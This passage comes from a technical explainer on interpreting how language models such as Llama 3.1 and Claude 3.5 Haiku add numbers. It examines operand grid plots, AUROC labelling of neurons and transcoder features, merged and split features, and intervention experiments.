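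For 4, 6 and 8, scores were higher but generally still below 0.8, and the one exception, for 4, was the neuron for odd sums again. The formula above shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all odd sums, and the rule is "the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4". The neuron is active on all of the rule's cells and on about a third of the others, so its AUROC is ½ + ½ × (1 − ⅓) = 0.83. For any odd remainder, the results are:

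| Divisor | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of an odd-sum neuron | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

A neuron that distinguishes only odd from even has an AUROC close to 0.8 on a ones-digit rule. The real odd-even neuron appears in the ones-digit results, with an AUROC of 0.812 for sums that end in 9. A cut-off of 0.8 is therefore too low to identify a ones-digit neuron, while 0.9 avoids this mistake.

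The control covers only sums, so it doesn't contradict Nikankin and colleagues, who kept divisors such as 3, 7 and 13 on their list but applied the list to operands as well as results, and to four operations. But their study had no comparable control, so it's harder to say how many of their modulo labels are false matches.

### Tens digits or approximate size?

Arora and colleagues ran the same search for the tens digit of the sum. They found many neurons with AUROCs of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, but the grids were noisier. For tens digits of 1, 2, 5 and 7, no neuron had an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may respond to the approximate size of the sum instead of computing the digit.

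A high AUROC alone doesn't rule out a wrong label. Suppose a magnitude feature responds equally to all sums from 88 to 96 and to no others. It is active on 658 of the 1,000 cells where the tens digit is 9 and on 179 of the other 9,000, so its AUROC for that digit is 0.82. A feature for the tens digit would also be active in the corner of the grid where sums run from 190 to 198, but those 45 cells barely affect the overall score.

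### How a good score can mislead

Such studies make many comparisons. The modulo rules of Nikankin and colleagues include 83 remainders, each of which can apply to a, b or the result. That makes 249 rules per neuron and about 800,000 comparisons for 3,200 neurons. With this many comparisons, high scores can arise by chance, mainly for rules that cover very few cells. If a unit responded to cells completely at random, its AUROC for a rule that covers 1,000 cells would almost always be within 0.03 of 0.5. For "the sum is 5", which covers six cells, the same unit would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of an AUROC of 0.9 or more. A search through 300,000 such units would find about twenty that score this high.

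Real units are not random, though, and a pattern with one cause can partly match a rule for a pattern with a different cause, as the band from 88 to 96 does. The modulus control is useful here because it tests real neurons, with whatever patterns they have, against rules that should fail.

Another safeguard is to choose the label on one set of prompts and score it on a different set, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. Splitting the cells of a grid at random isn't enough, because cells from the same stripe would end up in both sets. Holding back a whole range of operands, such as all those above 200, is a harder test. The multi-result labels lack this safeguard, because the program chooses the set of results from the neuron's strongest prompts and then checks whether the set accounts for enough of those same prompts.

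Overlapping rules make it easy to overstate what a neuron does. One addition neuron in the last layer of Llama3-8B has three labels: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with a 5 in the tens place. The ten number tokens it promotes most are 250 to 259. The rule "the result is in the 250s" may therefore describe the neuron better than any of the three labels, or all of them together.

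Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 after looking at the data. They had no correct labels to compare against, so they estimated by hand how many false matches and missed matches different thresholds would produce. They also left out some divisors, such as 12 and 14, because no neuron had matched them. These are reasonable ways to build a classifier, but they make the 91% figure hard to interpret. When a neuron scores 0.6, two fifths of its strongest prompts don't fit its label. Reporting the share of labelled neurons at several thresholds would show how much the result depends on the threshold.

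A label can match exactly the cells where a unit is active and still miss most of the variation in activation among them. Suppose a unit's activation is 9 on half of the cells where the sum ends in 5, 1 on the other half and 0 everywhere else. The label "the sum ends in 5" has perfect precision, recall and AUROC, but it explains only 58% of the variance. The unexplained variation can affect the model's answer. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more neurons with matching labels on average, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

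## How does a plot show that a feature merges several rules?

A merged feature is a unit that takes two or more separate rules to describe and is active whenever at least one of them holds. For example, a unit for "the sum ends in 5 or a is in the 30s" is merged, whereas a unit for "the sum ends in 5 and is below 100" follows one rule with a condition attached. On the plot, the second rule adds coloured cells to the diagonals for sums ending in 5, while the condition removes some of the cells on those diagonals.

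### Four plots that look mixed

Suppose someone labels four hypothetical units "the sum ends in 5", but none of their plots shows exactly the twenty diagonals that the label predicts.

Unit A's plot combines two unrelated shapes. The unit is equally active wherever the sum ends in 5 or a is between 30 and 39, so the plot shows the diagonals with a solid stripe ten columns wide laid over them.

Unit B covers several lookup-table entries with the same result. It is equally active on _6 + _9 and _7 + _8, in either order, and on no other sums. It looks like a mix of rules if we describe the operands, because the two lattices have no operand ending in common, but it looks like a single rule if we describe the result, because all 400 active cells have a sum that ends in 5.

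Unit C follows one rule cut by a condition. It is equally active wherever the sum ends in 5 and is below 100.

Unit D follows one rule with faint noise. Its activation is 10 on all 1,000 cells where the sum ends in 5, and 1 on another 900 cells scattered at random.

The table scores "the sum ends in 5" on each of them.

| Unit | Active cells | Precision | Recall | AUROC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
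| A: two shapes | 1,900 | 53% | 100% | 0.95 | 47% |
| B: two lookup entries | 400 | 100% | 40% | 0.70 | 38% |
| C: one rule, cut | 510 | 100% | 51% | 0.76 | 48% |
| D: one rule, faint noise | 1,900 | 53% | 100% | 1.00 | 99% |

No single column separates all four. A and C have almost the same variance explained, but A has low precision and C has low recall. A and D have identical precision and recall, and differ only in the measures that use the strength of the response.

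B and C have similar scores throughout, so the reader has to tell them apart by where the blank cells are. C is blank on whole diagonals in one half of the grid, while B has gaps on every diagonal with more than a few cells. B also fails the rectangle test for one-step units, because it is active on (36, 59) and (37, 58) but not on (36, 58) or (37, 59). If B is a transcoder feature, it must therefore rely on an earlier combination of the operands. The simplest description of B is a sum feature missing three of its five lookup-table entries.

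### How a merged unit can score 0.95

The figures for unit A are easy to check. The ten columns of the stripe contain 100 cells that satisfy both rules, ten in each column. The unit is active on 1,000 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,900 cells. All 1,000 cells that fit the label are active, which makes the recall 100%, and 1,000/1,900 gives a precision of 53%. Of the 9,000 cells that don't fit the label, 900 are active, so

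AUROC = ½ + ½ × (1 − 900/9,000) = 0.95

The label "a is between 30 and 39" also covers 1,000 cells and gets the same scores. Two unrelated labels can therefore both reach an AUROC of 0.95 on one grid. A researcher who tested only one of them would have little reason to look for the other.

The same thing can happen with two versions of one rule. Suppose a unit responds equally to all sums that end in 6 or 7. For the label "the sum ends in 6", all 1,000 matching cells are active, and so are the 1,000 of the other 9,000 cells whose sums end in 7. The AUROC is ½ + ½ × (1 − 1/9) = 0.94, and it is the same for the label "the sum ends in 7". The next table extends the calculation to units that respond equally to more last digits.

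| Last digits the unit responds to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for each of them | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Precision for each of them | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

A cut-off of 0.9 accepts units that respond to two digits, and a cut-off of 0.8 accepts units that respond to up to four. Precision is a much better warning that a unit merges several rules, because it halves as soon as the unit responds to a second digit.

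The labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It gives a unit a rule's label only if at least 60% of the unit's strongest cells fit the rule, so a unit can receive labels for two rules of equal size only if the rules share at least a fifth of their cells. The rules for unit A share a tenth, so the unit cannot receive both labels. Its 1,900 active cells are equally strong, so a random 1,000 of them would contain about 526 that fit each rule, short of the required 600, and the unit would probably receive neither label. If the diagonals were slightly stronger than the stripe, the method would label the unit "the sum ends in 5" with a perfect score and miss the stripe.

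Counting a neuron's labels under this method therefore doesn't show whether it merges several rules. Two labels often describe overlapping rules, and a neuron with one label or none may still be merged. Some of the 9% of important neurons that received no label could merge two equally strong rules, though nobody appears to have checked this. Counting types of label doesn't solve the problem either, because different rules can be of the same type. Naganna and colleagues compare neurons by heuristic family, and "the result ends in 6" and "the result ends in 7" both belong to the family of digit patterns.

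### Neurons listed under two digits

Several neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score highly for two digits at once. The figures in the table below come from the search by Arora and colleagues, which ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the output rather than by their activation. L20/N3964 means neuron 3964 in layer 20. The sign at the end of each label shows whether the entry covers the neuron's positive or negative activations.

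| Entry | Property of the sum | AUROC | Average attribution where it holds | Average attribution elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20/N3964− | ends in 6 | 0.912 | 1.09% | 0.21% |
| L20/N3964− | ends in 7 | 0.924 | 1.19% | 0.20% |
| L20/N11837− | tens digit is 3 | 0.932 | 1.05% | 0.14% |
| L20/N11837− | tens digit is 4 | 0.926 | 1.02% | 0.14% |
| L21/N10677− | ends in 1 | 0.999 | 2.40% | 0.04% |
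| L21/N10677+ | ends in 2 | 0.187 | −0.13% | −0.02% |
| L28/N10436− | ends in 7 | 0.990 | 1.70% | 0.00% |
| L28/N10436+ | ends in 6 | 0.808 | 0.36% | 0.12% |

L20/N3964 comes close to the invented unit for sums that end in 6 or 7, which would score 0.94 on both. The averages "elsewhere" look high only because each one includes the other digit. The average over the other eight digits is about 0.09%, roughly a twelfth of the neuron's value on 6 and 7. The neuron's effect is therefore concentrated on two last digits, and the label "the sum ends in 7" would miss nearly half of it.

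We can't tell from these scores whether the neuron follows two rules or one broad rule. The scores also don't show where it is active, because they rank estimated effects. Arora and colleagues print a grid only for the highest-scoring neuron for each digit, and L20/N3964 is not the highest for 6 or 7.

L20/N11837 is the highest-scoring neuron for a tens digit of 3, so its grid is among those published. Sums with a tens digit of 3 or 4 lie in two bands, from 30 to 49 and from 130 to 149. The neuron scores above 0.92 for both digits, which requires an effect in both bands. A unit that responded equally to every sum from 130 to 149, and to nothing else, would score only 0.79 for 3 and 0.74 for 4. One rule could still cover both bands, if the neuron responds when the last two digits of the sum are between 30 and 49.

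The best short label for L21/N10677 is still "the sum ends in 1". The attributions don't support adding "2" to the label, although the neuron's activation is negative when the sum ends in 1 and positive when it ends in 2. The positive activation has a negative attribution, so it slightly lowers the scores of the model's leading answers. This effect is about an eighteenth as large as the one for sums that end in 1. The AUROC of 0.187 shows only that the small negative effect occurs more often, or more strongly, on sums that end in 2.

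L28/N10436 is a better example of a neuron that uses both signs. Its negative activations support the answer when the sum ends in 7, and its positive activations support it, more weakly, when the sum ends in 6. L28/N9154 does the same for 8 and 7. Such a neuron could act as a switch between neighbouring digits, since changing the sign of its activation reverses its contribution to the residual stream. A plot of only the activation's size would make the neuron look as if it merges two digits, and a plot of only positive values would hide its main role. Transcoder features can't have this double role because their activations are never negative.

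An entry can have a high AUROC for a set of sums because it acts mainly on the other sums. L31/N9428−, which covers a neuron's negative activations, scores 0.939 for sums that end in 5, but its average attribution is 0.00% on those sums and −0.61% on others. These activations reduce the scores of the leading answers almost everywhere except on the diagonals where the sum ends in 5, so a grid for this entry would show blank diagonals on a coloured background. The same neuron's positive activations support the answer on sums that end in 5, with an AUROC of 0.946, so both signs are tied to the same digit.

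### Taking a mixed plot apart

A reader who suspects a merger can find the best single rule, mask the cells it covers and see whether the rest of the plot has a pattern. The search needs a list of candidate rules and a score such as F1:

```
remaining = all 10,000 cells
found = empty list
repeat:
    score every candidate rule by F1 on the remaining cells
    best = the candidate with the highest score
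    if best does no better than the control rules: stop
    add best to found
    remove best's cells from remaining
```

The control rules, such as "the sum is divisible by 7", should fail. They show how well a rule can fit the remaining cells by chance.

For unit A, the diagonals and the stripe tie in the first round, with an F1 of 0.69 each. If we mask the diagonals, 9,000 cells remain, and 900 of them are active. All 900 are in columns 30 to 39, and every remaining cell in those columns is active. The rule "a is between 30 and 39" now has perfect precision and recall, so the search returns two rules.

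The program has to exclude the masked cells from the comparison. If it only made them blank, each column of the stripe would have ten holes, and the reader might wrongly conclude that the second rule was "a is in the 30s and the sum doesn't end in 5".

For unit D, the 900 active cells that remain have no pattern. About nine of the 90 unmasked cells in each column are active, and the same is true of each row, so the search stops after one rule. A faint stripe would instead fill certain columns and leave the others empty. Faintness alone is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a regular pattern is noise.

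The strength of the response on cells that fit both rules is a clue to how the feature came to merge them. A transcoder feature adds separate inputs together before applying its threshold. If one input adds 4 when the operands' sum ends in 5, another adds 4 when a is in the 30s, and the threshold is 2, the feature's activation is 4 on cells that fit one rule and 8 on cells that fit both. Each rule then explains 50% of the variance in activation, and together they explain all of it.

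Unit A doesn't follow this pattern, as it is no more active on the 100 shared cells than anywhere else. Each rule explains 47% of the variance, and the sum of their contributions explains 95%. The remaining 5% comes from the shared cells, where adding the contributions predicts a stronger response than the unit shows. This suggests the two rules don't reach the unit as independent inputs. An earlier feature might merge them, or a negative input might cancel the excess when both rules hold.

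We can then check whether the same output is useful in each part of the plot. A feature promotes the same outputs whichever rule activates it, because its output weights are fixed and only the strength varies. Suppose unit A promotes numbers that end in 5. This helps on the diagonals, but on the 900 other cells of the stripe it promotes a wrong last digit, which other units have to outweigh. If the feature promotes something useful in both parts, the two shapes may serve one purpose. Comparing the average attribution in each part distinguishes these cases. Unit B would pass this check, because all its active cells need an answer that ends in 5.

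For transcoder features, the last step is to train a transcoder with more features (a larger dictionary) and look for features that cover the same cells. If one new feature covers the diagonals and another covers the stripe, the smaller dictionary probably merged two rules that the model represents separately. But if the new features cover "the sum ends in 5 and is below 100" and "the sum ends in 5 and is at least 100", the larger dictionary has split a single rule, which is not evidence of a merger.

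The reader can't check a neuron by trying a larger dictionary, but can separately plot the two readings of the residual stream that a gated neuron multiplies. If both readings are negative, their product is positive, so the neuron can have a second positive region that comes from the same two readings as the main one. On a plot of the product alone, this region would look like an additional rule.

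### Why rules get merged

A model with more concepts than neurons has to let them share. Four neurons, for instance, can represent six rules if each rule activates a different pair:

| Rule | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | active | active | | |
| Q | active | | active | |
| R | active | | | active |
| S | | active | active | |
| T | | active | | active |
| U | | | active | active |

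Each neuron's grid would show three overlaid shapes, but the model could still distinguish the rules by which pair of neurons is active. This works only if the rules rarely hold at the same time. If P and U both hold, all four neurons are active, just as when Q and T both hold. A researcher who plotted only neuron 1 would see that it merges P, Q and R, but not how the model distinguishes them.

A transcoder can separate these rules if it has enough features, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. Some of what is missing ends up in the reconstruction error. When a dictionary has too few features, a single feature can also partly capture two rules.

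### Features that are too narrow, and the holes they leave

Adding features makes a dictionary more accurate, but it can also cause feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace one general feature. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew.

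Splitting would divide one familiar shape among several operand grids. For example, five features could each respond to one pair of last digits that gives a sum ending in 5, and each grid would show a lattice of 200 cells. All five grids would look clean, but none would show that the model might treat all 1,000 cells alike. To detect this, the reader has to add up the grids of features with similar outputs. Ameisen and colleagues do something similar by hand when they group related features into "supernodes", but they warn that the grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

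In feature absorption, a related fault, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a more general one, which leaves a hole in the general feature. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Similarly, a feature for the exact sum 95 could take over that case from a feature for "the sum ends in 5", leaving a diagonal missing from the general feature's plot.

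The way they train the transcoder gives it a reason to do this. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty on activity at each token is

penalty = sum over features of tanh(c × size of output weights × activation)

where c is a constant. The tanh function rises towards 1 and then levels off, so the penalty for strongly active features is close to a count of how many are active. If both features respond whenever their rules hold, they are active 1,000 + 96 = 1,096 times over the whole grid. If the feature for 95 also carries the message "ends in 5", the general feature can stay silent on that diagonal, and the total falls to 904 + 96 = 1,000. The reconstruction can be just as good, with about 9% less activity to penalise.

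The feature that causes the hole in the general feature's grid may itself have a clean grid, with one diagonal and no stray cells. Its extra role appears only in its output weights, which would promote 95 and also resemble the general feature's. A reader who finds a missing diagonal can therefore compare the output weights of the features active there with those of the general feature. If none are similar, absorption is an unlikely cause.

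A larger dictionary reduces merging but tends to increase splitting, so no size avoids both problems. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a smaller transcoder might produce features at a more useful level of generality but would capture less of what the model does. They think the solution probably requires dictionaries that can hold both general and specific features.

### Could a merger be one rule that nobody has named?

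The number of rules in a plot depends on the list of candidate rules. A unit for odd sums needs five rules if the list contains only last digits, and one if it includes "the sum is odd". L19/N5338, another neuron in the tables of Arora and colleagues, is a less obvious case. Its negative activations score 0.862 for a tens digit of 2 and 0.829 for a tens digit of 7. A single rule could cover both, because sums with either tens digit leave a remainder between 20 and 29 when divided by 50. Apart from rules for the tens digit, the search included only divisors up to 10, so it could not have found this rule. Feucht and colleagues did find neurons with a period of 50 in the base version of the same model, which makes the single rule more plausible.

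The pairs of last digits also look less arbitrary when considered together. Three entries score at least 0.8 for two last digits: L20/N3964− for 6 and 7, L19/N12494+ for 0 and 1, and L19/N10804− for 8 and 9. All three pairs are neighbours, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 90 if the pairs were random and 9 and 0 also counted as neighbours. These are the only neurons in the ones-digit table from layers 19 and 20, and the rest come from layers 21 to 31. The model may first represent the last digit roughly and then more precisely. Three neurons are too few to establish this, but we would expect neighbouring digits from a smooth wave, not from rules merged to save space.

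A wave of period 10 that peaks halfway between 6 and 7 would give L20/N3964 the same AUROC of 0.94 on both digits as two separate rules. The two explanations differ on the neighbouring digits:

| Explanation | AUROC for sums that end in 5 or 8 | Average on the other eight digits, compared with 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate digit rules | 0.39 | 0% |
| One wave | 0.72 | 15% |

The AUROC for the wave uses its full range of values, while the average includes only its positive half. The published averages give about 8%, which is between the two. The neuron's effect seems to be sharper than a single wave but not confined to two digits. Its AUROCs for 5 and 8 would be more informative, but both explanations predict scores between 0.2 and 0.8, which the table omits. Publishing all ten scores for each neuron would make this comparison possible.

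A transcoder can hide the fact that a model uses a single rule. In a joint review of research on tracing computations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Their example is addition, where other researchers found numbers arranged on a helix but the transcoder produced lookup-table features. The review raises a similar doubt about rhymes. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the model really combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split up something simpler.

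Any set of cells fits a single rule if the rule can be a list, so a single description has to do more than fit. It should have fewer adjustable parts than the rules it replaces, and it should predict cells that weren't used to choose it. "The remainder after dividing by 50 is between 20 and 29" meets the first requirement and makes predictions for sums above 198. "The sum ends in 5 or a is in the 30s" only joins the original two rules with "or". The wave formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to neurons in GPT-J is harder to judge because it has separate terms for a, b and a + b. It could describe stripes and diagonals in one equation, but a neuron whose fit had large terms for both would still be responding to two different quantities.

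The grid barely covers the numbers that distinguish some merged rules. Ameisen and colleagues show the output weights of a feature that promotes numbers starting with 95 and, less strongly, numbers ending with 95. From 0 to 999, both rules include 95, but only the first includes 950 to 959 and only the second includes 195, 295 and so on. Sums on the grid stop at 198, so the rules share the diagonal for 95 and differ only in the four cells where the sum is 195. If the feature responds to the same kinds of sums as it promotes, its operand plot would look almost like that of a single rule.

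The appendix to Nikankin and colleagues' paper has the best-documented collection of candidate plots. For each of the four operations, it shows four randomly chosen neurons with their activation patterns, the ten number tokens they promote most and an incomplete list of their rules. A separate table shows neurons that affect the answer but match none of the rules. Nikankin and colleagues say these could still be part of the model's "bag of heuristics", depending on "our ability to comprehend the abstractions they implement". Masking would be a useful test for both groups. A labelled neuron's list of labels is incomplete if masking its strongest rule leaves a second clear shape. Masking might also separate an unlabelled neuron's pattern into two familiar shapes, in which case explaining it requires no new kind of rule.

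## Does the pattern show what the feature does to the answer?

An operand grid plot shows which operands a unit responds to, not how the unit affects the answer. To find that effect, researchers have to examine the weights that carry the unit's output to later layers, or change the unit's activation and see whether the answer changes.

### Output weights

When a transcoder feature is active, it adds a fixed vector to the MLP output at each layer it writes to. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token by comparing the residual stream with a vector for that token. Apart from normalisation, a feature's direct effect on the score of the number n is therefore

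change in score = activation × (sum of the feature's output vectors · vector for n)

The part in brackets is the output weight for n. Suppose a feature has an output weight of 0.5 for every number that ends in 5 and zero for all others. If its activation is 4 on "36+59=", it raises the score of 95 by 2, but it raises the scores of 85 and 105 just as much. If the weight were 0.5 for all numbers, the feature wouldn't help the model choose between them, even if its grid showed a clear pattern.

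Ameisen and colleagues found that the output weights of several of Haiku's addition features match what the grid suggests. The _6 + _9 feature directly promotes numbers that end in 5, and features for approximate size promote numbers in a range that fits the operands. By contrast, one of the miscellaneous features promotes small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360, a set that no rule about last digits or approximate size would describe.

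Output weights show only a feature's direct effect on the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the _6 + _9 feature in a journal citation prompt, the direct effect on the prediction was weak, and the effect through later features was much stronger. The direct and indirect effects can conflict. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its "4 + 5" features directly push towards the answer 9, but they also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. A reader with only the grid and the output weights would conclude that these features work against the right answer.

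### Connections between features

The same kind of calculation gives the virtual weight between two features:

V = (sum of the earlier feature's output vectors up to the later feature's layer) · w

where w is the later feature's list of encoder weights.

Even among large virtual weights, many connections are unused because the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They then sampled 1,000 features that are active on addition prompts and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active on the same token.

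Restricting the features to those active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts removes most of this clutter. Most of the remaining connections make sense given the grids of the two features they connect. Add features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features, and all of them contribute to the output. This order matches the one the parallelogram constraint suggests, but the evidence is separate because the virtual weights come from the trained transcoder, not from the shapes in the grids.

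The restriction doesn't remove every unused connection. A feature for _6 + _9 and a feature for "the sum ends in 4" both pass the test, but they are never active in the same cell, so a positive weight between them would have no effect on these prompts. A reader can check for overlap by multiplying the two grids cell by cell.

Weighting each connection by joint activity, as described earlier for empty regions, handles such cases but introduces another bias. Take three invented features whose activation is always 0 or 1, and compare two inputs to the feature for "the sum ends in 5":

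| Earlier feature | Active cells | Cells shared with "the sum ends in 5" | Weighted connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| _6 + _9, either order | 200 | 200 | 0.2 × V |
| active on every addition prompt | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 × V |

The feature with a solid grid gets the same weighted connection as the lookup-table feature even if its virtual weight is only a fifth as large. Ameisen and colleagues likewise observed that some extremely small virtual weights become strong connections after weighting. But the solid-grid feature has the same effect on the later feature in every cell, so it can't help that feature distinguish sums that end in 5 from other sums.

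Virtual weights also leave out attention. They describe how features at the "=" token influence one another, but not how information about 36 and 59 gets there from the operand tokens.

### Changing the features on 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether Haiku itself relies on these connections by changing groups of features while the model processed "calc: 36+59=". They multiplied a group's activations by −1 and inserted the change into the model's MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. The later layers then ran as usual, except that attention patterns stayed fixed at their original values. The researchers recorded the other groups' activity and the model's answer.

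Suppressing the last digit of either operand shut down the whole ones-digit path, from the _6 + _9 features to the features for "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum ends in 95". The rough path, including the feature for sums near 92, stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough size of either operand reduced the rough lookup-table features and the sum features that depend on them, but did not affect the ones-digit path.

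This two-way result is better evidence for separate paths than either half alone, because an intervention that simply damaged the model should have impaired both paths each time.

The answers are harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take such "numerology" too seriously.

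The warning is justified because the two-path account predicts that the model will lose the last digit, not that it will add the other digit to itself. If suppression replaced the 5 with one of the nine other digits at random, at least one of the two guesses would be right about 21% of the time. The tens digit stays 9 in both 98 and 91, which fits the account much better than the particular last digits do.

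Two more interventions acted later in the computation. Suppressing the _6 + _9 features spread the model's answer over a range of about 5. This range may come from a third path in Ameisen and colleagues' graph, which carries the size of the sum with moderate precision and would remain without the digit lookup. Suppressing the feature for "the sum ends in 95" spread the answer over a wider band, which they think may come from the feature for sums near 92.

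It is less clear why suppressing "ends in 6" gives one confident wrong answer while suppressing the lookup-table features gives a spread of answers. Without "ends in 6" as input, other lookup-table features may become active and supply a wrong digit, whereas suppressing the lookup-table features themselves would leave nothing to replace the lost digit. Plotting the activity of all the lookup-table features after each intervention would test this explanation.

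### What the experiments could have disproved

Some of these results were almost inevitable. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the score of an answer. The researchers freeze the attention patterns, so suppressing A changes B's input by an amount that follows from fixed weights. They therefore get the drop in B "for free", as they put it. The method guarantees the direct effect on every feature up to the last layer of the intervention, so only results further along the chain are informative.

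| Result of suppressing "ends in 6" | Could the experiment have failed to show it? |
|---|---|
| The _6 + _9 features become weaker | Hardly, if they read the suppressed features directly |
| The rough path survives | Only through indirect effects, if the direct connections are weak |
| The feature for "the sum ends in 95" becomes weaker | Yes, if it comes after the intervention range |
| The answer changes but stays in the 90s | Yes |

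Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important check. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. Ameisen and colleagues chose the layers less strictly, typically trying several ranges and using the one with the largest effect.

The intervention may also be too strong. If a feature with an activation of 3 were the model's only source for the digit, setting the activation to 0 would remove the digit. Setting it to −3 changes the residual stream by twice as much and adds a signal in the opposite direction. Transcoder activations are never negative, so the resulting state may never occur on ordinary text.

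Ameisen and colleagues report that they often need negative values to change the output meaningfully, and they suspect this is because their features capture each mechanism only in part. Haiku's reconstruction error of 21.7% makes this plausible, because some information about the operands could reach later layers through the part of the MLP output that the transcoder misses. That figure is an average over general text, so the error on addition prompts could be higher or lower.

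Freezing attention may also exaggerate an intervention's effect. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs to attention heads on a prompt about a name. When they froze the other heads, they had to change the inputs to fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate. The experiment didn't involve sums, but it suggests that a model can partly offset an intervention if its attention is free to change.

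### How well the graph predicts changes in the model

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small change in the model and in its simplified copy, then compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The two figures are consistent, since two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

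The agreement gets worse over later layers. The direction of the predicted effect drifts gradually, while its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The detailed results are for 18L, not Haiku.

The poor agreement limits what the graph can predict, but it doesn't undermine the intervention results. Haiku's own later layers produced the answer 98, so that result stands even if the simplified copy would have predicted something else. But the explanation of the result, a chain from digit features to lookup-table features to sum features, runs through several layers, and the copy is least reliable across that many layers.

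Predictions about individual links between features have a better record. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the later features changed. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

### Activation grids and attribution grids

In the same tests, the researchers compared three ways to predict which features would change the model's output most when switched off. A feature's influence through all paths in the graph was the best predictor, followed by its direct connection to the output and then its activation. A deeply coloured cell therefore shows that a feature responds strongly, but it is a relatively poor guide to how much the answer depends on that feature.

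An attribution grid, like those Arora and colleagues draw for neurons, is better evidence that the model uses the feature. Its gradient runs through all the later layers, so the score includes both direct and indirect effects.

Arora and colleagues tested this kind of attribution by intervening in the original model as it chose between singular and plural verbs. They left the highest-scoring neurons unchanged and set all others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. When they instead set those 200 to their averages, nearly all of the preference disappeared. This strongly supports the scoring method, though verb agreement may be an easier case than addition.

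Attribution is still an estimate, because it treats attention patterns as fixed. For the prompt "Answer with yes or no. 18+5=23?", Kamath and colleagues found that features for numbers 5 apart affect where certain attention heads attend, and that those heads distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones. Attribution can't explain why the heads attend where they do. The researchers also found no clear evidence that Haiku first computes the sum and then compares it with 23, so the existence of sum features doesn't show that the model uses them whenever a prompt contains a sum.

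A third kind of grid would avoid the estimate. For each pair of operands, a researcher could switch off the unit, run the model again and colour the cell by the change in the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. This would take 10,000 extra runs per unit, which is practical for the few dozen units that matter most. Nikankin and colleagues did something close to this when they ablated labelled neurons, but they averaged over samples of prompts instead of mapping the whole square.

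### Does a transcoder compute the way the model does?

A transcoder can reproduce the model's MLP outputs accurately but compute them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using one unit for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned the same units. When one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature for that input, although the original network treated it like any other. Some of the general features shifted and were no longer active on that input.

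On an operand grid, the same fault would appear as one feature with a single coloured cell and a more general feature that leaves that cell blank. A feature for "50+50" alone might therefore reflect how often that sum appears in the transcoder's training data, rather than a fact the model has memorised.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have the additional weakness that they can leave out the intermediate steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network with a known multi-step computation, which a CLT can rewrite as a sum of one-step computations that produces the same output.

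The penalty on activity helps explain why training might favour one feature that writes to two layers over two separate features. Suppose that, in Ameisen and colleagues' formula, the quantity inside tanh is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer. Its penalty is then 0.96. If the feature also writes equally strongly to a second layer, the size of its combined output weights grows by a factor of √2, and the penalty rises only to 0.99. A separate feature for the second layer would add another 0.96.

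For addition, this could exaggerate the direct route from lookup-table features to the answer. Haiku might always compute "the sum ends in 5" as a separate step, while the transcoder's _6 + _9 feature writes that result straight to the last layers. The output weights would then be accurate for the transcoder but not for the model.

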